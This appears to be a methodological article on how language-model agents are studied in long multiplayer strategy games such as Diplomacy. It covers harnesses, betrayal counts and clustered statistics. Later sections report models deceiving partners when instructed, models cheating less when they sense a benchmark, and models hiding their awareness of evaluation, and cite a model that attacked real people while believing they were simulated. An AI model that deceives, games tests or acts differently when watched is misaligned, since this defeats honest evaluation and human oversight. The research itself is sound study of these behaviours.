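# Methodological problems in studying language-model agents in long multiplayer strategy games

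## How a language model plays a long strategy game, and what a study records

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text, so they can play any game whose situation and moves a programmer can put into words. Several research groups have had them play long strategy games for several players, to see how the models form alliances and when they keep or break them. Much of this work uses the board game Diplomacy, and some uses the computer game Civilization. The conclusions a group can draw depend on the rules of the game, the software that connects the game to the model, and the number of games played.

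### The rules of Diplomacy

The American game designer Allan Calhamer finished Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each command one of Europe's great powers before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, players draw their countries at random, and nothing else in the game depends on luck. A player's seat is the country they draw.

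The map has 34 supply centers, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four, the other six powers start with three each, and twelve start unowned. A player wins by holding 18, one more than half. If nobody reaches 18, the survivors may agree on a draw, or the game stops after a fixed number of turns and the player with the most centers wins. Players quickly take the unowned centers. Calhamer (1975) points out in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that after this, a power with the average share of about five centers can grow only by taking them from another power.

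Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Each turn opens with negotiation, when players talk privately in pairs or small groups. They may say anything, and no agreement is binding. Every player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. After the fall turn, players who have gained centers build new units and players who have lost centers remove some. Researchers call the game with negotiation full-press and the game without it no-press.

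All units are equally strong, so an army that attacks a lone defender by itself fails. A second unit can give up its own move to support the attack, and the two together defeat the defender. Allies are valuable because the supporting unit can belong to a different player.

Suppose France has an army in Marseilles and wants Burgundy, where a German army stands. England has an army in Belgium, next to Burgundy, and privately promises France to support the attack. If England writes that order, France attacks with a strength of two against one and the German army has to retreat. If England orders its army to hold, the attack is one against one and neither army moves. France learns which order England wrote only when the players reveal their orders, too late to change its own.

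The promised support can also fail without bad faith. England may write the order it promised, but a German army in Holland may attack Belgium in the same turn, which cuts the English support even if it fails to drive the English army out. Or England may write an illegal order by mistake, which the rules treat as an order to hold. In all of these cases the French army ends the turn in Marseilles and the German army in Burgundy, so anyone who wants to know whether England betrayed France has to look at the order England wrote.

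Calhamer's advice to players helps explain why a count of betrayals is hard to interpret. He warns that a player who makes no alliances invites suspicion and an early attack, so agreements are worthwhile even though anyone may break them. He advises players to "stab" an ally, meaning betray them by surprise, only when the attack will overwhelm the victim, and to time it to capture centers in the fall, when ownership changes. He also recommends pacts to stay out of certain border provinces, because breaking them gains a player little at first. So a player who rarely breaks a promise may be reliable, may have promised only what was easy to keep, or may never have had a good opportunity to stab.

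### How Civilization differs

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to Civilization VI, a game in which each player builds an empire up from its first city. The benchmark is called CivBench VI here because an unrelated benchmark for Civilization V has the same name. A game can last more than 300 turns and offers six ways to win, including conquest, science and religion. Most of the map, about 4,000 tiles, stays hidden until the player explores it. The rules let players sign trade deals and formal alliances. In CivBench VI, one language model plays against the game's built-in opponents, so it cannot bargain with another language model.

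### One turn through a harness

A language model cannot see the board and retains nothing between requests, so each request must include whatever it needs to know about the game. Software called a harness supplies this information, delivers the model's messages, checks its moves and handles errors. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness for full-press Diplomacy on top of an existing program that implements the rules.

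At the start of each turn, the harness gives the model a text description of the game. For each province the player holds, it lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign units with the path to them, and the nearest supply centers the player does not own. For example, a model playing Italy with an army in Venice reads that Austria holds neighboring Trieste and has a fleet there. The harness adds the position of every unit, the orders of past turns, and the model's current goals, ratings of the other players and recent private diary entries. Researchers choose how to present this information, and their choice affects how the models play. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, recalls that the team first gave the models long tables of territories, units and possible moves. Games froze halfway through a move and the models acted more or less at random until the team rewrote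 the description in plain language.

Next, the models negotiate in one or more rounds. In each round, they all write at the same time, either to individual players or to everyone, so they can reply to a message only in the next round. Afterwards, each model writes a summary of what it agreed to, what it plans to do this turn and whether it means to keep its agreements. It also updates its goals and rates the other players on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Duffy and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it will not see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, and that it must pass on what matters to its "future self". A model that leaves a promise out of its summary may then break that promise without having decided to.

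To choose orders, the model receives a list of its units' legal moves. It writes out its reasoning and then the orders in standard notation, such as "A PAR - PIC" for an army going from Paris to Picardy. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or returns something unreadable or illegal, the harness prompts it again. If that also fails, the unit holds by default or, during negotiation, the player sends nothing. The rules program then works out the result, which involves no chance. The text for the next turn includes the new position, the diary and the ratings.

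Full-press Diplomacy harnesses differ in how much room they give a model to bargain. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a livestreamed version from the same project, let each model send up to five messages in a negotiation phase. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a running league, each player writes one public message and up to six private ones before every turn and sees two years of past moves. Claude plays every seat except those left to simple scripts, and contestants compete by writing different prompts for it. Players can also attach a pledge in a fixed form, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the software logs any breach as a stab.

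In CivBench VI, Andrews and colleagues give the model 76 commands, some of which act on the game while others return information, and the model gets most of its information this way. In their worked example, the model requests an overview, lists its units, finds a hostile warrior three tiles from an undefended settler, and attacks the warrior with a mounted archer. It ends the turn with a diary entry under five headings: events, standings, problems with the commands, plans and predictions. The model sees a rival's progress toward victory only if it requests that information. If it does nothing while a friendly neighbor wins the game, it may have chosen to stay loyal, or it may not have checked the neighbor's progress.

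### What a finished game leaves behind

A complete log of a game contains its outcome, the moves, the messages and the private notes. The outcome is the winner, or each player's supply centers at the end and the year any player dropped out. The moves should include both the orders as the model wrote them and the orders the game carried out, because a default hold and a deliberate one look the same on the board. The messages show who promised what to whom. The private notes are the diary, the summaries, the ratings and the reasoning before each order.

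In the Burgundy example, the messages contain England's promise and the moves show whether England kept it. The notes may show whether England meant to keep the promise when it made it, which would distinguish a lie from a change of mind. But the model writes a diary entry because the harness asks for one, and the order that follows may not come from the reasons the entry gives. Asking for a diary may also change how the model plays. Andrews and colleagues describe their diary as both an intervention and a measurement, because it contains plans that the model had to write down.

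A single game produces many messages but only one outcome. A game of Diplomacy from 1901 to the end of 1925 has 50 turns. With seven players and three rounds of negotiation per turn, the models write up to 1,050 batches of messages. Few teams can read that much for every game, so many use a model judge, a second language model that labels promises as kept or broken.

### Three kinds of claim, and the statistics they need

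A researcher may use such records to claim that a behavior can occur, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that it is more common in one model or condition than in another.

One game is enough to show that a model can betray an ally on purpose, provided the log contains the promise, the order as the model wrote it, and enough of the rest of the game to rule out a software fault or a misread rule. The reader also needs the prompt. If the researcher told the model to deceive, its deception shows that it can follow that instruction but little about what it would do without it. It is far harder to show that a model does not betray its allies. If a model breaks no alliance in 20 games, its true rate of betrayal could still be as high as 14% of games, because a model with that rate would get through 20 games without a betrayal about one time in twenty.

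A claim about how often a model betrays other players needs a denominator. Betrayals per promise, per game, and per opportunity where betrayal would have helped the model are different quantities, and a model can score high on one and low on another. The claim also needs a description of the games it covers. In many studies, one model, the focal player, takes a single seat, and the researchers draw the other players from a fixed opponent pool. If the model always plays France against six weak opponents, its betrayal rate describes those conditions, and extending it to other seats or stronger opponents requires further argument or more games.

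Even then, chance affects the result. *Statistics Done Wrong* (Reinhart, 2015) gives the example of a fair coin tossed 100 times, which will rarely land heads exactly 50 times. The standard error measures how much the share of heads would typically vary if somebody repeated the 100 tosses many times. For a share p in n independent tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of repetitions fall within two standard errors of 50%, which gives Reinhart's range of 40 to 60 heads.

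In practice nobody knows the true share, so researchers have to estimate it from the results. If an unfamiliar coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, the estimate is 60%, and the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way, from 50% to 70%. If the 100 tosses were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tosses.

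Now suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 60% of the time. A tester who calls a coin unfair only when it gives fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads in 100 tosses will catch this one about half the time. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. With 1,000 tosses, a fair coin nearly always gives between 469 and 531 heads and the biased one gives around 600, so the tester will hardly ever miss the bias. Researchers usually accept a power of 80%. At 50%, a finding of no difference is very weak evidence, because the test would miss a real difference of that size half the time.

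Comparing two models is like comparing two coins when nobody knows how often either lands heads. Both estimates have errors, so the comparison needs more data than testing one coin against a known 50%. If one coin lands heads 50% of the time and the other 60%, a test with 100 tosses of each will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 400 tosses of each. The two models must also play the same seats against the same opponents through the same harness, or something other than the models may cause any difference in their results. Andrews and colleagues call their 23 games "a pilot, not a model ranking" and describe patterns that recur across models, which is a much safer use of a sample that size.

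Unlike coin tosses, promises within a game are not independent of each other. If an early war leaves France surrounded, it may make dozens of later promises from the same desperate position, and these will tend to be kept or broken together. A whole game is the closest equivalent to a single toss, so 100 promises from five games provide less information than 100 tosses, possibly much less.

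## What open-ended games show that matrix games cannot

If a whole game of Diplomacy counts as roughly one coin toss, researchers need a good reason to use it instead of a matrix game, whose rules fit in a small table of payoffs. The best-known matrix game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

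### The case for matrix games

The prisoner's dilemma has a known solution for players who care only about points. In a single round, both defect. If both know that there will be ten rounds, they defect in round 10 because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since both will defect in round 10 anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A researcher can compare every choice a model makes with this prediction, and never has to judge whether a move was cooperative, because the payoff table defines which moves are cooperative.

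Matrix games are also short enough to play thousands of times. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 simple games from economics, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions and bargaining games, in 51,906 trials. Each trial is one complete play of a game, usually ten rounds. The prompt labels the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and the software randomizes the letters and their order, so a model's bias toward the word "cooperate" or the first option cannot distort the average. Opponents include other models and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

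The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. A researcher could not compare the last round with earlier ones this way in Diplomacy, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last chance to retaliate.

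However, the two ends of the range come from different designs. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other as well as the fixed programs, with five trials per combination. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only the fixed programs, with one trial each. Different opponents can hardly explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time right after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Smaller differences between the two groups are much less certain. The trial counts are also inconsistent, since Affonso reports 54,560 trials for the first group alone, which is more than the total.

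Affonso planned to vary the story around the games and the personality in the prompt, but did not do so at scale. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a narrower study, shows why such details matter. The researchers had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas for less than $160, with each model playing a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties, which they multiplied by a common factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompt in five languages and told each player it was either cooperative or selfish.

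Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes, so a player who cares only about the penalties should cooperate exactly as often as before. None of the five models did. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied little, from 37% to 45%. Grok 4.20 cooperated least of the five at the smallest scale (27%) and most when the original penalties were doubled (91%), so a researcher who tested only one scale could have ranked it first or last.

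Han and colleagues then averaged the results of the games for each of the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, and asked how much of the variation among these averages each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Payoff scale | 5.8% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Model × payoff scale | 17.9% |
| Model × language | 17.0% |
| Language × payoff scale | 3.6% |
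| Remainder | 8.7% |

The rows with a multiplication sign are interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Going from the smallest payoff scale to the largest raised GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate from 44% to 65% but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 79% to 68%. Opposite changes like these cancel in the average, so payoff scale looks unimportant alone but matters three times as much in combination with the model. The language shares need some caution because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward.

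These results count against treating a cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model. They also support using matrix games, since the researchers could find the problem only because they knew the correct effect was zero and could run every combination. A Diplomacy prompt contains far more arbitrary details than a payoff table, so varying them all is impractical.

### What the payoff table leaves out

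Two-player matrix games are of limited use for studying alliances because they settle in advance most of what allies have to work out for themselves. The missing features are easiest to see in a small open-ended game, such as the one that *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts from the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which are grouped into four regions. Each player has a secret objective to hold two particular regions, and the first to achieve their objective wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can attack neighbors, send up to two troops to support a rival, and open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, though no agreement is binding.

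In a matrix game, the researcher chooses the opponent. In this strategy game, a player gets one negotiation per turn, so researchers can measure which rivals it approaches and which it ignores. People who played against the models approached an average of 1.94 of their three rivals per game, while the models approached 1.60 from the same starting positions.

The players also negotiate their own terms. Suppose Red asks Blue for two troops and offers to stay out of Blue's region for a turn. Blue can accept, demand a longer truce or send only one troop, so researchers can study how good a bargain each player gets. Per deal, people promised support 0.06 times and were promised it 0.35 times, while the models promised it 0.38 times and were promised it 0.28 times. A prisoner's dilemma cannot show this difference because its payoff table fixes in advance what each player gains or loses by cooperating.

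In a game with three or more players, one player can turn another against a third. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Yellow betrayed Green without moving any troops, so a researcher who counted only attacks would have blamed Blue.

The balance of power between players also shifts. Round 10 of a prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as round 1, but in Diplomacy, France and England may start as allies with three supply centers each and have 14 and 6 a few years later. Support that was harmless to England in 1902 could now give France the last four centers it needs to win. If England breaks the alliance then, it may still have been willing to keep its word while the two were equals.

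In a repeated matrix game, a player who defects faces the victim again in the next round unless the game is over. A Diplomacy player can escape an ally's revenge by taking its last center, which eliminates it. Players can also eliminate allies in So Long Sucker, a short four-player game in which players need allies to survive but only one can win. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating as soon as its opponent could no longer punish it, so it might also turn on an ally it could eliminate, but only a game with elimination can test this.

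In open-ended games, there can also be a delay between a promise and the move that keeps it. Blue may promise Yellow two troops on its next turn, but the other three players move first. By then, an enemy may have captured the territory that Blue was supposed to reinforce, or Yellow may have attacked Blue's other ally. Whether Blue has broken its word depends on what the two players meant, so O'Neill and colleagues used a model as a judge to record when each promise fell due, and a program then checked the promise against the moves.

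Finally, models in an open-ended game don't choose from a fixed menu of "cooperate" and "defect". They can do things nobody had listed beforehand, so the researcher has to decide afterward how to classify those actions. Affonso measures forgiveness as the chance that a model cooperates right after its opponent has defected. In the game above, Blue betrayed Yellow halfway through, and Yellow pretended to forgive it and renewed the alliance. Yellow then used Blue's support, betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won. Affonso's definition would count the renewed alliance as forgiveness.

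### Why results from pairs do not add up to alliances

Testing every pair of models in a matrix game does not establish which models would side with each other in a larger game. Suppose three models, A, B and C, can share 6 points, but any two of them can agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Earlier tests showed that A cooperates 80% of the time with B and 80% with C. In the new game, A can ally with only one of them. The earlier results are consistent with A always picking B, always picking C, or picking whichever offers more.

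Theory does not predict which alliance will form either. Suppose any two of three players can agree to split 6 points between them. If A and B agree on 3 points each, C can offer A 4 and keep 2. B now has nothing, so it can offer C an even split, which C prefers to its 2 points. That leaves A with nothing and free to make the next offer. Whatever the split, the excluded player can make one of the other two a better offer, so no agreement is stable on points alone. Which alliance forms, and how long it lasts, must depend on something else, such as who speaks first, who is persuasive or who has kept promises before. Researchers use long games to study these factors.

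Cooperation also means something different in games with more than two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation raises the two players' joint score and harms nobody. In Diplomacy, when England supports a French attack on the German army in Burgundy, it cooperates with France by harming Germany. A model's high cooperation rate in two-player games therefore doesn't show whether it is generous to everybody or reliably helps one player attack another.

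### Designs in between

Researchers can study games that are simpler than Diplomacy but include a few of the features that matrix games lack. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) adds the choice of partners. It builds on hedonic games, in which each player has preferences over the groups it might join, which lets researchers analyze formally whether a grouping is stable. Its 2,400 episodes use three language models. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that experiments limited to two or three players cannot show how larger groups form coalitions.

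Another option is to keep two players and let them talk. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small open-weight models. In half of the games, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't affect payoffs or bind anyone. Of the rounds where players could have switched options, they did so in 63.8% without messages and only 18.9% with them. Most of this drop came from Qwen and Granite, which had alternated almost mechanically without messages. Their switching rates fell by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with only 15 and 8 for Gemma and Falcon.

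This is good evidence that messages can steady a model's play, but it doesn't show whether the messages are honest. A player that promises to cooperate before every round and defects every time counts as perfectly stable by this measure, because it never switches. The short rounds did allow a control that would be hard to fit into a long negotiation. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with one message changed, for example to unrelated text or to text attributed to the other player, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of seeing any message.

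*Cooperate to Compete* includes every feature from the previous pages in a game that was still practical for O'Neill and colleagues to play 1,136 times. In the main experiments, they drew players from six models, chose one as the focal player, and changed its instructions while keeping the same 162 starting positions. With ordinary instructions, the focal player won 36 of the 162 games, or 22%. Without the ability to negotiate, it won 20. If negotiation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 13 times in 1,000 (*p* = 0.013). The other three players could still negotiate with each other, so the experiment measured the effect of excluding one player from negotiation, which no two-player game could have measured. It did not test what happens when nobody can negotiate.

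Telling the focal player to deal with only one partner had a less certain effect. The player won 27 games, a drop that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but it kept 77% of its agreements, up from 71%.

One instruction was for the focal player to use deception when necessary. A model judge that could read the player's private reasoning then found deception in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%. The share of agreements the player kept fell only from 71% to 62%, so most of the extra deception must have taken some form other than a broken promise, such as hiding a motive or misdescribing the situation. A matrix game could not have distinguished these forms of deception from broken promises, because the only way to wrong a partner in such a game is to defect. The deceptive player won 53 games, although lying may not be the whole reason, because the instruction also led it to approach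 more rivals. The 21% figure is a better guide to what the models do unprompted, but even then the rules stated that deals were non-binding and that only one player could win.

Forty people played 82 games and won 41.5% of them, against 22.0% for the mixed group of models from the same positions. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed group kept 70.2%. That difference is well within chance (*p* = 0.43), so it does not support the claim in the paper's summary that people were significantly less reliable partners than the models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people. Even that gap is not a like-for-like comparison, because people and models had promised different things.

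### What realism costs

The richness of these games also makes their results harder to interpret. A model has little room to misread a choice between two lettered options, but it can easily misunderstand a rule of Diplomacy, and the mistake may look like betrayal. O'Neill and colleagues accepted less realism for this reason. They cut Risk from 42 territories to 12 and dropped the real place names, partly so that models could not rely on what they had learned about the original game. They considered Diplomacy so complex that skill at planning matters more than skill at working with others.

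Open-ended games also lack a known right answer. If a model cooperates in round 10 of a prisoner's dilemma, the researcher knows that it gave up points. The researcher has no such figure for judging France's attack on England in 1905 in a game of Diplomacy. The attack may have been a brilliant betrayal, a blunder or a sensible precaution, and the final result doesn't show which, because good decisions sometimes lead to losses.

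It is not yet clear whether behavior in matrix games predicts behavior in open-ended ones. Affonso lists this as untested for negotiation in ordinary language, and his study has little overlap with *Cooperate to Compete*, though both include Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Affonso's games, the model rarely forgave a defection, cooperating only 0.4% of the time afterward, and it never cooperated in the last round. In *Cooperate to Compete*, it kept more than three quarters of its agreements but deceived its partner in 31% of negotiations. Both results fit a player that is loyal while loyalty benefits it, but the opposite results in *Cooperate to Compete* could have been explained just as easily. To find out whether behavior in one kind of game predicts behavior in the other, researchers would have to test many models in both and see whether their rankings agree.

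### When the model knows it is playing

Even a perfect measurement of betrayal in Diplomacy would only cover behavior in a game. Bluffing is part of Diplomacy, as it is of poker, and a person who lies in the game may be honest at work. The prompt also tells the models that they are playing a game. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking game can draw out deception that a model would refuse if asked for it directly. This is a reason to study games, but it also means that the rate of deception in a game may differ greatly from the rate elsewhere.

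A model may also suspect that the game is a test and behave as it thinks the testers want. Its written reasoning will not reliably reveal this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's study, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Diplomacy diary that never mentions a test is therefore poor evidence that the model did not suspect one.

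A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose had a large effect, and correct and false descriptions of that purpose shifted their results in opposite directions. If this carries over to Diplomacy, a model that believes the game is a test of strategy may betray its allies more often than one that believes it is a test of honesty.

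The newest models may react to a smaller hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

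Bad behavior in a simulation can still be informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that attacked real people during a security test and often justified this by reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. The paper recommends treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. Betrayal in Diplomacy is weaker evidence, because the rules permit lying and nobody outside the game gets hurt. Researchers studying alliances can at least check how much the setting matters by running the same game with different stated purposes and reporting the betrayal rate for each. To extend the result to an AI agent that negotiates with a company's suppliers, they would need to observe the same model in that job, where it could profit from breaking its promises.

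## How much results vary from game to game

In CivBench VI, Claude Opus 4.6 played the same Civilization VI map six times, winning two games and losing four. A researcher who had run only one of those games would have seen either a clear success or a clear failure. Researchers need to know how much results vary with the same setup before they can tell whether a different prompt, opponent or model affects them.

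### Why long games end so differently

Language models give varying results even when they work alone. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as classifying DNA sequences, and ran it more than 18,000 times while varying its model, instructions and time limit. Differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for about 54% of the variance in the scores of genuine attempts. The agent had no opponents and at most 20 minutes per run.

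Small differences can grow over a long game. Each supply center in Diplomacy sustains a unit, which helps to capture more centers. Suppose again that France attacks Burgundy and England has promised support. If England keeps its promise, France gets an army next to Munich, and Germany has to defend itself. If England holds instead, the German army stays next to Paris, and France has to keep units at home. Although the two games at first differ by only one order, a few years later France might have ten centers in the first and two in the second.

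In CivBench VI, Andrews and colleagues report that the spread in scores grew as games went on. Claude's average score rose from 97 ± 10 at turn 50 to 394 ± 86 at turn 150, so the average grew fourfold and the spread ninefold. For GPT-5.4, the spread grew from 5 to 84. Most of the difference came from science, which unlocks technologies that produce more science.

Elimination makes an early difference between games permanent. If Turkey loses its last center in 1904, Russia can send its southern units west, and every other player faces a different balance of power for the rest of the game. An eliminated player also makes no more promises, so a count of a player's promises over many games comes mostly from the games in which that player survived.

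A betrayal has similar effects. When England breaks its promise, France may record this in its diary and lower its rating of England, and the harness includes both in France's later prompts. France may then turn down an English offer in 1904 and approach Germany, which changes what Germany can offer Russia. Within a few turns, hardly any messages would match those from a game where England kept its promise.

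Diplomacy has no dice, but its results can still vary from game to game. If researchers fix which model plays each country, two games can diverge only because a model wrote something different or the software behaved differently.

### Many decisions, few games

Suppose a researcher records *n* promises in each of *m* games and calculates the share that the focal player broke. This share is uncertain for two reasons. Some games contain more betrayal than others. The variance of the underlying betrayal rate from game to game is σ²_between. Within any one game, the player also keeps some promises and breaks others, which adds a variance of σ²_within. The variance of the overall average is

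σ²_between/*m* + σ²_within/(*mn*),

and its square root is the standard error. Labeling more promises per game shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more games, so even an unlimited number of promises from eight games would leave an uncertainty of σ²_between/8.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply the same formula to test questions that a model attempts repeatedly. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts at the same question, 400 attempts give a standard error 68% smaller when divided evenly among 100 questions than when divided evenly among ten. In Diplomacy, games correspond to questions and promises to attempts.

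The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between games: σ²_between/(σ²_between + σ²_within). If σ² is the total variance, the two parts are ρσ² and (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these into the formula gives

σ²/(*mn*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that *mn* independent promises would have. The second, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because the promises come in groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the design effect to plan trials that assign whole seminar groups of students to a teaching method. It puts most intraclass correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, though they vary very widely.

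The effect is large in long games because each game contains so many promises. Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises in eight games per model. If the focal player made 50 promises in each game and broke half of them, the 400 promises would be worth the following:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent promises | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
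| 0.05 | 3.5 | 116 | 4.6 points |
| 0.20 | 10.8 | 37 | 8.2 points |
| 0.50 | 25.5 | 16 | 12.6 points |
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 17.7 points |

If the correlation between promises in the same game is 0.20, labeling 100 promises per game instead of 50 across eight games raises the equivalent number of independent promises from 37 to 38. Playing 16 games and labeling 50 promises in each raises it to 74.

Variation between games can determine whether chance could explain a difference between models. Duffy and colleagues found average betrayal rates of 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 51.2% for Kimi-K2, a gap of 16 points. If each game had 50 independent promises, the standard error of that gap would be about 3.5 points, and chance could hardly explain it. If promises within a game were correlated, with an intraclass correlation of 0.20, the standard error would be about 11 points and the gap could easily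 be due to chance. The 50 promises and the correlation are assumptions, but the paper reports that betrayal rates varied widely from game to game for three of the four models it tested, including Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The simplest safeguard is to calculate one betrayal rate for each game and compare the two sets of eight rates. This also prevents one long game from dominating the result. If France makes ten promises in each of four games and 160 in a fifth, the fifth game supplies 80% of the promises but only one of the five rates.

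Ignoring the groups can greatly understate the uncertainty in much simpler tests too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzed results on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but accounting for the grouping tripled it to 1.34.

### The Diplomacy benchmark

In their main benchmark, Duffy and colleagues tried to reduce variation by holding almost everything constant. The tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six countries. Each tested model played 20 full-press games, which stopped at the end of 1925 if nobody had won.

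The researchers gave each game a single score:

score = last year alive + supply centers + years left when the player won, if it won.

The published averages imply that years are counted from 1900, so a player eliminated in 1908 gets 8 points. One that survives to the end gets 30 points with five centers and 40 with fifteen. A player that wins in 1915 with 18 centers gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Being eliminated in an early war can therefore lower France's score by more than 20 points compared with merely surviving.

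OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2 ± 3.1, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 ± 3.7. The results table does not define the ±. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained for no-press Diplomacy, uses it for one standard error. Other papers may use it for the standard deviation, which measures how much single games vary, or for half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors.

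A reader can work out which one Duffy and colleagues used, because they also report that o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 0.65 points with *p* = 0.79. If two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Each reading of the ± therefore implies a different *p*:

| Reading of the ± | Standard error of the difference | Implied *p* |
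|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of single games | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Standard error | 4.8 | 0.89 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 2.5 | 0.79 |

Only the last reading reproduces the published value. It gives o3 a standard error of 3.1/1.96 = 1.6 points, and multiplying this by √20 gives the standard deviation of its individual games, about 7 points. The same calculation for other models shows that the spread depends heavily on the model:

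| Model | Average score | Implied standard deviation per game |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 2.3 |

The weakest models' scores probably vary so little because these models usually survive to 1925 with a few centers and score close to 30 points. A stronger model sometimes stalls and sometimes wins early, and an early win earns extra centers and bonus years. Telling the strongest models apart therefore takes the most games.

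The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The gap of almost 12 points between o3 and Gemma-3-12B is about seven times its standard error. But the top six models lie within 3.1 points of each other, and the gap between first and sixth place could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals overlap, but argue that the ranking still matches what is known about the models' abilities. Across 12 models, the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers, is 0.65. The broad split between strong and weak models could produce such a correlation even if the order of the top six were random.

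They suggest that more games or a later final year could separate the models better. More games certainly would, but a later final year might not, because it gives the effects of both accidents and skill more time to compound.

### The claim that negotiation holds o3 back

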